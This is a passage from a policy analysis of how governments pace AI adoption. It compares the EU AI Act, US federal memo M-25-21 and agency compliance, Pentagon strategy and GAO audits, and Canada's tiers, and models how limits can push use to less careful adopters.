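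That assessment has to state how often the agency intends to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect. An agency that moves from 500 claims a week to 5,000 may therefore have to update the document, but it does not need permission. The supplier does not have to repeat its own assessment either, because only a substantial change to the system or its purpose requires a new one. The Act limits some trials of unfinished systems in real conditions to six months, with one possible extension of six more, but no comparable limit applies once a system is on the market.

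Under this design, a regulator doesn't have to approve every expansion of every high-risk system in 27 countries. That would take an enormous staff, and many expansions would be harmless. Continuous monitoring could also catch a fault sooner than a review before each expansion would. But the deployer does the monitoring, and Michigan's unemployment agency shows that an organisation may do little to look for mistakes when its savings or revenue depend on the system.

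### Postponed duties and continuing adoption

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses such as benefits and hiring. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys, it moved the date from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply with the duties were not ready.

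The postponement delays the safeguards while adoption continues. If adoption in a sector follows the logistic curve with k at 0.5, about the rate among American businesses, a 20% share at the old date grows to about 33% by the new one. Two thirds more organisations would then have built the systems into their work before the duties began, and more would find it hard to stop using them.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore extend an older credit-scoring system to all its customers without coming under the new duties. Older systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. When the EU postponed the starting date, it gave suppliers 16 more months to bring systems to market under these terms.

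Enforcing the duties without usable standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Other laws still apply, including the EU's data protection rules on fully automated decisions. But the EU could have combined the delay with a temporary cap on new high-risk use, which would have limited exposure until the standards were ready.

### How the three approaches compare

| | Utah's pilots | California's driverless permits | EU AI Act |
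|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The company, which reports monthly; the state and outside auditors check it | The company, which must report crashes | The supplier and the deployer; authorities can demand it |
| Is moving up automatic? | No, the state must approve | No, the company must apply for each permit | There are no steps after first use |
| How fast can permission end? | At any time; a serious event brings back full review | Immediately, if the DMV finds an unreasonable risk | After an investigation, authorities can order withdrawal within 15 working days |
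| Stated statistical basis for thresholds | None, though some pass marks are numerical | None | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" |

Utah's approach comes closest to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because the state sees the results of each step before deciding whether to allow the next. It is also the smallest of the three, and its close supervision of a few companies would be hard to extend to thousands of employers. California has shown that it can send a company back to an earlier step, but this affected only one company's cars, and the regulator had to learn the crucial fact from someone else. California's permits also apply only within the state, and Uber once responded to a dispute over them by moving its test cars to Arizona.

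The missing statistical basis would be the easiest weakness to fix. A regulator could choose the highest failure rate it is willing to accept, then calculate how many cases must be reviewed. For a limit of one serious error in 1,000 prescriptions, it would require about 3,000 reviewed cases with no serious errors, which is 30 times Nolla's first stage. If that is too many for an acne pilot, the regulator could say so and justify a looser limit on the grounds that the likely harm is mild. At present, outsiders cannot tell whether the figure of 100 patients was based on a judgement about risk or chosen because it is a round number.

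Both American states could require that use grow only in steps because the activity was already illegal without permission, but most uses of AI need no permission. A benefits agency, for example, needs no licence to let software recommend refusing claims, so a legislature that wanted Utah's kind of control would first have to forbid the practice and then decide who may grant exceptions.

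## How government agencies pace their own use of AI

A government can slow its own agencies' use of AI by instructing them, without passing a law. The United States did this in April 2025 through a memo from Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, was mainly meant to speed up AI use and told federal agencies to remove barriers to it. But it also gave them a year to put safeguards on their most consequential systems or stop using them.

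### What M-25-21 requires

The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to jobs, housing and government services. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud and imposing penalties in benefit programmes, so the benefits agency's system would qualify. To treat a listed use as not high-impact, an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

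The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt used a fixed rule to average incomes, so the memo would not require these safeguards for a similar federal system.

High-impact AI needs seven minimum practices, most of which affect some part of the safety margin.

| Required practice | What it could mean at the benefits agency | Effect on the safety margin |
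|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Running closed claims through the system | Finds some errors before anyone is exposed |
| Impact assessment | A written account of benefits, harms and data quality, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system | Delays first use |
| Monitoring | Periodic human checks of live decisions | Shortens the detection lag |
| Training | Teaching caseworkers how the system fails | Shortens the detection lag |
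| Human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | A caseworker who can stop a refusal | Shortens the correction lag |
| Appeals | Timely review by a person | Shortens both lags |
| Feedback | A way for claimants to report problems | Shortens the detection lag |

Agencies must complete testing and assessment before they first use a new system. Systems already running had until April 3, 2026, to comply, and agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by then.

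M-25-21 therefore limits the pace of adoption, but only loosely. It delays first use until the testing and paperwork are done, and it can require an agency to stop using a system. It doesn't restrict how much use grows in between. Agencies must reassess a system after a significant modification, including a major change in its scope or purpose, but the memo sets no threshold for volume. An agency that went from processing 500 claims a week to 5,000 of the same kind could reasonably conclude that it hadn't significantly modified the system.

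### Pilots and waivers

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify and centrally track it. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

An exemption like this is reasonable because an agency can't learn how a system performs on live claims without running some, and a full assessment before a two-week trial might cost more than the trial. But the memo doesn't specify how large a limited pilot may be. If an agency with 100,000 claims a day used AI on 2% of them for 130 working days, the pilot would cover 260,000 claims. That is nearly 70 times the 3,800 per arm needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. At an error rate of 2%, about 5,200 claimants would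 receive a wrong decision. A better rule would limit a pilot to the number of cases needed for its test and make monitoring compulsory.

The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if applying it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

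Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the memo with the Biden administration's 2024 version. The pilot exemption is new, and Langevin considers the grounds for waivers more permissive than before. The claim about waivers is doubtful, because FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* quotes the same two grounds from the 2024 policy. Agencies also seem to have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found about 20 compliance plans from 2025, and no agency said in its plan that it had approved a waiver.

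### What happened at the deadline

The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026, and compared the answers with the agencies' published inventories of AI uses. The results were mixed, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
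| Labor | Full compliance, with any use that fell short paused or ended; one high-impact use listed |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Some safeguards for two high-impact uses, with no information on appeals; a third use retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
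| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs pulled back four of the 94 high-impact uses it would otherwise have had in operation, and Labor implied in its statement that it stopped any use that failed. But a completed field in an inventory shows only that someone wrote an answer, and the form would look much the same whether the agency had tested 50 cases or 5,000.

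The agencies without an update include some whose mistakes could do the most harm. Homeland Security agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, which may explain part of the delay. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. No agency in FedScoop's account faced a penalty for being late.

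Reclassification is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff probably use them mostly for office work, which is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The original label may therefore have been wrong.

The Small Business Administration's case looks worse. It reported no high-impact uses to OMB, but its inspector general found that its inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers said the pilot was not high-impact even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and fraud detection is on the memo's list. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better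 process for identifying high-impact uses. Record-keeping is uneven even for uses that agencies label correctly. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the tax agency inconsistently tracked data-quality checks for its high-impact models.

### Loosening a limit by redefining it

In August 2026 the government's personnel office narrowed the reach of the safeguards in hiring without changing M-25-21. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, listed four uses of AI that the office considers generally not high-impact:

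- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening and summaries
- checking files for completeness before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate

M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the second item matters most. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, relies on the phrase "principal basis". He argues that when an official independently reviews the application, evaluates the reasoning and then decides, the decision is based mainly on the official's own review rather than the AI's summary. Human sign-off alone isn't enough, and if officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact and all seven safeguards apply.

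Adam Starr, the office's chief information officer, argues for the change in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Many staff avoid trying AI because they risk accusations of misuse, while the benefits go to other parts of the agency. Applicants then take other jobs and posts stay empty. This problem is the reverse of the one at the benefits agency, where incentives favour moving too fast.

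FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how the memo treats applicant evaluation. A summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even if an official makes the final decision. Other agencies had already used reasoning similar to OPM's in their inventories to conclude that tools that don't make decisions directly are not high-impact.

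Kupor's test may not protect applicants if officials have too little time to read their files. Suppose 300 people apply for a post and a full review of each file takes 12 minutes, or 60 hours in all. If the official has 10 hours, each applicant gets two minutes, which is enough to read the AI's summary but not the file. That use would be high-impact under Kupor's test. But the agency classified it before anyone saw how the official would work, and the classification removed safeguards, including the monitoring that could reveal the problem.

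Kupor does keep some checks. Officials must be able to trace a summary to the original documents, and agencies should sample outputs for accuracy, especially for rejected applicants. An agency could also plant a few wrong summaries, as in the benefits agency's pilot. If officials miss most of them, the AI is a principal basis for the decisions, even if the agency has recorded otherwise.

An agency can loosen a pace limit faster by reclassifying AI tools than through any approval process. If it has 20 hiring tools waiting for assessment and decides that 15 are not high-impact, those 15 can go into use the same day, untested and with no change to the rule. A waiver would at least need a risk assessment and a new certification every year, whereas a finding that a use isn't high-impact has no expiry date. Setting an expiry date for these findings and having someone outside the agency recheck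 a sample would close much of that gap.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so the Pentagon mostly sets its own pace there. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the name the Defense Department now uses, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. Its deadlines are short:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Components justify any refusal to share data with the department's AI office | 7 days |
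| Each military department and command names at least three projects to follow the lead projects | 30 days |
| Suppliers' newest models are ready for use | 30 days after public release |
| Contracts for AI services start to include "any lawful use" terms | 180 days |
| Seven lead projects hold a first demonstration with users | 6 months |

The lead projects include AI models for three million staff and agents that support battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification as possible blockers. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the secretary, Pete Hegseth, as summing up the approach with "Speed wins; speed dominates".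 Leaders receive monthly reports on the speed of deployment, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth's strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It describes military AI as a race in which a slow force may meet a better-equipped enemy. It also says that models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model is less capable than it could be, and that field experiments produce feedback within days, so forces can learn by doing. It also implies that delay harms soldiers when a better tool would have warned them of an attack.

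These reasons support some of the projects much better than others. The department can quickly expand its use of AI agents to file travel claims and learn from the mistakes, because someone can correct a misfiled claim, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building. Reversibility matters in the same way in Gans's model. The strategy applies the same ranking of risks to both kinds of project without estimating either risk. Its argument about rivals raises a separate problem, that restraint in one country may shift use to another.

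The 30-day target also leaves little time for tests. A 19-day comparison of error rates, like the one in the benefits agency's plan, would leave 11 days for security checks, approval and repairs. A fault that takes 90 days to appear would be missed in that time, and a newer model might arrive before the fault did. The department could reduce the problem by using new models immediately for office work and keeping tested ones for targeting, but the strategy is to use the latest models across all levels of the force.

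The board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so Congress could protect a stage gate by putting it in one. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of it.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026. The department calls its approach Responsible AI and adopted a plan for it in 2022 with 64 lines of work. A central office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. In February 2026, officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and thought the real total was probably higher.

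The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by that month (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). The council in which the services coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they ran into during that time.

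By April 2026, the department had completed 35 of the 64 lines of work, or about 55%. It had planned to complete 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). GAO found that the department counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working, so these percentages are a weak measure of safety.

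GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports the answers:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
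| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had one or had taken steps towards one |

The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, though ten selected uses can't represent all 378. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the new strategy, so the strategy did not cause these gaps, but it told the department to speed up while they were still open. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs.

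### Whether more time helps without reviewers

Extra time helps only if there are people to do the reviews. Suppose an oversight office has filled three of its ten posts, and each staff member can review one AI use a month. If the department starts ten new uses a month, the backlog grows by seven a month and reaches 84 after a year. A six-month halt to new uses would let the office clear only 18 of them. With all ten posts filled, the office would have kept up without a halt.

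The Pentagon's division does not review every use itself, so this example shows only how a shortage of staff builds up. A similar shortage could exist in the services that do the reviewing. GAO's earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025, so the department could hardly know whether it had enough reviewers.

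Civilian agencies have similar difficulties. Veterans Affairs reports problems complying with federal AI policy and hiring AI staff, according to GAO, even though the department gave one of the fullest responses to the April deadline. Langevin argues that M-25-21 leaves so much to each agency that safeguards will depend more on an agency's resources than on the risks it runs. For example, a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its procedures when larger agencies had theirs in place.

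At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that cuts to staff and contracts had made keeping a person in the loop to review AI "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and ran on a network that the department had analysed and was continuously monitoring. He also wanted national rules for AI.

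This is a sensible trade for routine IT work, because an agent that can do little needs less supervision. It works less well for benefit claims, where the harm comes from the decision itself and network monitoring would not reveal a wrong refusal. If an agency can't afford people to check refusals, it can let the AI grant claims and leave every refusal to a caseworker. If it can't afford the caseworkers either, it has no safe way to automate refusals, however long it waits.

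A pace limit could account for staffing by letting each new use of AI start only after its review is complete. An office that can review three uses a month could then start no more than three a month. Leaders who wanted to go faster would have a reason to hire reviewers, but only if skipping the review were harder than paying for it. That is probably not the case at the Pentagon, where a board meets every month to remove barriers.

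### Canada's tiers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, sorts systems into four levels by the harm their decisions could do. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines the system's level.

| Level | Likely effects of the decisions | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | The system may | No special approval |
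| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Canada's directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid it by arguing that its AI only summarises. It also covers software that follows fixed rules, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt. At the top two impact levels, departments need a contingency plan or backup system in case the automated one is unavailable, which makes a rollback more realistic.

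The four levels mainly limit how much authority a system has. A Level II system can handle any number of cases once it is running, although the department must update its assessment when the system's scope changes. Canada's immigration department uses software under these limits to sort visitor visa applications. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. A fault that wrongly favours applicants can therefore still affect many cases quickly, but a wrongful refusal requires an officer's decision.

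Departments score their own systems, which gives them room to choose a convenient level. A score of 51 to 75% of the maximum puts a system in Level III. Strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%, so a system at 58% can drop to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The reduction rewards departments for consulting people and checking their data, but it can also remove the requirement for a human decision-maker because the other safeguards look strong in the written assessment. Level IV systems, however, need the consent of ministers outside the department. M-25-21 requires no such consent, and an agency's own officials classify its systems, accept the risks and grant the waivers.

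## Whether limits move risk to less careful adopters

The organisations that obey a limit on AI adoption tend to be the ones with lawyers, logs and reviewers. A limit may therefore hold back the users most likely to notice a fault, while people who still want AI use it where nobody monitors its use or checks for errors. Canada's ministers, for example, can refuse to approve a Level IV system, but they have little control over an official who pastes a case file into a chatbot at home, and none over a foreign government that automates the same work with fewer checks.

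Firms that bear little of the damage from AI have the most reason to adopt it quickly, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, so those who get around a limit may also be the least careful. If so, a limit could reduce the use of AI and still increase the harm.

### When leakage makes a limit backfire

Suppose a limit prevents A uses of AI, each of which would have caused h1 incidents on average. A share m of those uses reappears elsewhere, where each causes h2 incidents. The number of incidents then changes by

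A(m·h2 − h1)

A limit causes more incidents than it prevents when m, the share of prevented uses that reappear elsewhere, is greater than h1/h2, the incident rate of the prevented uses divided by that of the uses that reappear. For example, a limit that prevents one million uses with 1 incident per 10,000 avoids 100 incidents. If the uses that reappear cause 4 incidents per 10,000, the limit breaks even when 25% of the prevented uses reappear. If 10% reappear, they cause 40 incidents, so the limit still avoids 60 overall. If 40% reappear, they cause 160, so the limit adds 60.

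| Leakage (m) | Other users twice as harmful | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 fewer incidents | 60 fewer | No change |
| 25% | 50 fewer | No change | 150 more |
| 40% | 20 fewer | 60 more | 300 more |

A short pace limit can do lasting damage if people get used to working around the rules, because they may keep using their own tools even after the limit allows the uses it held back. Suppose a limit lasts six months and the people who switched to their own tools keep using them for another 18. For every use they made elsewhere during the limit, they make three more afterwards, still at the higher harm rate. With the same harm rates, the break-even point falls from 25% to about 8%.

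The formula counts only incidents that involve AI. Caseworkers also make mistakes when they decide claims without it, but those mistakes are a harm of delaying adoption, and they happen even if the limit moves no risk to less careful adopters.

### Employees who bring their own AI

The most direct evidence of leakage concerns employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice often called shadow AI. Survey results vary widely, partly because their questions differ. Particle's *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* covers a survey by the security company 1Password. MarketingProfs covers one by the news site Cybernews, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers one by the careers site Resume Now. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey that the computer maker Lenovo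 paid for, and Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports results from Microsoft's own survey.

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG, a consultancy, helped fund it, and the university's researchers ran it independently. It reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI on work computers, summarises the survey's results on rule-breaking.

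| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Used unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Lenovo, 2025–26 | 6,000 employees of large organisations | Use AI without oversight by the IT department | Up to a third |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Employees in 47 countries | Admit using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
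| Microsoft | UK employees | Use unapproved consumer AI tools at work every week | 51% |
| Cybernews, 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Use AI tools their employer has not approved | 59% |
| Microsoft | UK employees | Have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Resume Now, 2026 | 1,020 employees | Used AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

Several survey sponsors gain from alarming figures. Microsoft sells an assistant that employers can approve, and 1Password sells software for controlling what staff use. The Melbourne survey was done with the weakest commercial motive, and its wording is the clearest because it refers to breaking a policy.

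The other questions mostly count unapproved use, which is much broader than use that breaks a ban. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported them. Many employees do not know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 41 of the 65 staff surveyed were not aware of any AI policy, and 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details.

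Some people defy outright bans. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers prohibited generative AI. Three had used it anyway on their own laptops. They had an unusually strong reason, since AI helped them keep up with sighted colleagues, but their accounts show how a ban can move use onto equipment the employer cannot monitor.

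None of these surveys measures m. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much AI each employee would have used without the limit, and how much of that use moved to another tool. The share of people who break a rule can be far larger than the share of work involved. Suppose the benefits agency holds back a system that would have handled 5,000 claims a week, and 44 of its 100 caseworkers each paste five claims a week into their own chatbots. That is 220 claims, or leakage of 4.4%. The limit then backfires only if each of those uses is at least 23 times as harmful as a use of the official system.

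How harmful shadow AI is, meaning AI that staff use without approval, depends on the kind of harm. A caseworker with a chatbot still makes the decision, so a wrongful refusal is probably less likely than under a system that refuses claims by itself. Privacy is still at risk, though. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It also cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a data breach because of shadow AI, and breaches cost $670,000 more on average where such use was heavy. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, because organisations that control AI badly may control everything else badly too.

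Either kind of harm is harder to find when workers hide their use of AI. In the Melbourne survey, 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. If several caseworkers' chatbots misread the same form, a reviewer would see what looked like unrelated mistakes by different people, with no log to connect them.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The nearest thing to an experiment took place in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns. The service returned late that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used other EU countries to estimate what internet activity in Italy would have been without the ban, then compared that estimate with actual activity.

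On a scale from 0 to 100, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were about 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and about 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

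The paper became known for another result, that Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two days. That figure counted only software releases by programmers who listed an organisation on their profile. The result did not hold in the revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been spending time on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

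Leakage could have been close to 100% or close to zero, because the missing effect has two possible explanations. Programmers may have got round the ban and kept using ChatGPT, or they may have stopped using it and produced as much as before because it had never made much difference to their work.

The search data can't settle this, because people who search for a VPN may not go on to use ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, and they point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. Programmers could also legally switch to other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of how the ban affected programmers, found that VPN searches fell back to their earlier level once the ban ended, but it also could not observe whether individual users got around the ban.

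Italy's case is more relevant to sudden bans on one popular product than to pace limits. A benefits agency that starts by using AI on 500 claims a week takes nothing away from its staff. But the ban does show that blocking one tool achieves little when similar ones remain available, and a pace limit could have the same weakness.

### Whether approved tools bring people back

Employers can try to reduce leakage by giving staff an AI tool that the organisation controls. The best evidence comes from Netskope, which sells software for monitoring cloud services. Netskope can record what its customers' staff do, which is more reliable than asking them.

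Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that, among AI users at its customers in Europe, the share using personal AI apps fell from 79% to 43%, while the share using tools managed by their employer rose from 28% to 72%. The share switching between the two rose from 7% to 15%, so the share using only personal apps fell from 72% to 28%.

This is good evidence for approved tools, with two reservations. Organisations that bought tools may have blocked personal apps at the same time, and the figures don't show the two effects separately. The number of people using personal apps may also have risen, even though their share almost halved. Netskope found that the number of people using online generative AI tripled in a year across all its customers. If the number in Europe also tripled during that shift, the number using personal apps there rose by about 63%.

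IT Brief UK reports, citing Netskope data, that unapproved use also stopped declining around March 2026 and has since risen slightly. By then, 30% of AI users at work used only personal apps and another 14% used both personal and approved apps. Some may have no approved tool or only a poor one. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools often don't meet employees' needs.

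An approved tool adds some risk, so it reduces harm only if it replaces enough unapproved use. In the example of one million prevented uses, leakage of 40% would cause 160 incidents. Suppose an approved tool cuts leakage to 15%, or 60 incidents, and staff use the tool for 300,000 of the prevented uses, causing 30 more. The total is 90, slightly fewer than the 100 expected with no limit. The benefits agency could improve on this by restricting what the tool may do. It could let caseworkers use an approved assistant to summarise long letters safely, which would give them less reason to use unapproved ones, and still hold back automated refusals.

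### Customers who go to less regulated firms

Private firms face a further problem, because their customers can leave. The best-measured case of this is the American mortgage market after the financial crisis, when regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so escape much of this regulation, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015 (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*).

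To find out why, they compared places where new regulatory burdens, such as higher capital requirements, fell more or less heavily on local banks. Banks withdrew more where the burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In their economic model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation caused. It is not the leakage rate, m, which is the share of the banks' lost lending that shadow banks picked up. Suppose shadow banks gain 50 loans, 30 of them because of regulation. Regulation then accounts for 60% of their growth, but leakage depends on how many loans the rules stopped banks from making. If the rules stopped 40 loans, leakage is 75%. If they stopped 300, it is 10%.

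The study also doesn't establish that shadow bank loans did more harm than bank loans. The mortgage market therefore shows that business moves to shadow banks, but h2 remains unknown. Seru (2019) later concluded that regulators must analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together.

How much business a limit on AI would move depends on what the AI does for customers. Few loan applicants will notice if a bank lacks AI that only saves a little office work, but many will notice if it lacks AI that approves loans in minutes. Buchak and colleagues found that online shadow banks charged about 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $450 in the first year. The mortgage evidence therefore applies fairly well to lending, insurance and other services that people choose on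 price and speed, though no published study appears to have measured m for a limit on AI in any of them.

The objection that limits move risk to less careful adopters applies poorly to a benefits agency. The law lets no other body decide its claims, so claimants can't go elsewhere. This is the strongest reply to the objection for courts, tax offices and most other public bodies. Hospitals fall between these bodies and firms whose customers can leave. An unconscious patient does not choose a hospital by its software, but someone with a rash can ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a dermatologist.

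Caseworkers could still use AI on their phones for statutory work, and if a limit covers only software that an agency runs itself, a contractor could process claims with its own AI. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on outside firms while it built and ran MiDAS. An agency can prevent contractors from bypassing the limit by writing it into the contract and requiring a log of every claim on which the contractor uses AI.

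### The test cars that left California

On December 21, 2016, California revoked the registration of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where it did not need a permit (Los Angeles Times, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with a statement that California "puts the brakes on innovation and change" (SFBay, *Uber's driverless cars leave California for Arizona*).

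Fifteen months later, on March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. They also found that Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to prevent a crash in an emergency, and that person was looking at a phone.

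The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing risks and did little to check that its operators were watching the road.

This is the most vivid example of leakage, but it doesn't prove that a permit would have saved her. California required companies to train operators and have them actively monitor the car. But Uber had also trained its operator, and requiring operators to pay attention doesn't ensure that they will. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had compared the safety effects of different states' rules.

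Uber moved all 16 of its self-driving cars in California to Arizona, so 100% of the testing that California prevented moved elsewhere. Leakage may have been even higher, because Uber also planned to expand in Arizona. But most companies stayed in California. Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016) reports that 20 other companies already had the permit Uber refused. By January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator.

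The leakage formula leaves out the rule's effect on the companies that stay, which a fair account has to include. Suppose 21 companies would each cause one incident without the rule, and the one that leaves because of it causes four in its new location, adding three incidents. The rule still reduces total harm if it cuts incidents among the other 20 companies by more than 15%, since 15% of 20 is three. A limit that most users accept can therefore reduce harm overall even if everyone who refuses it moves elsewhere.

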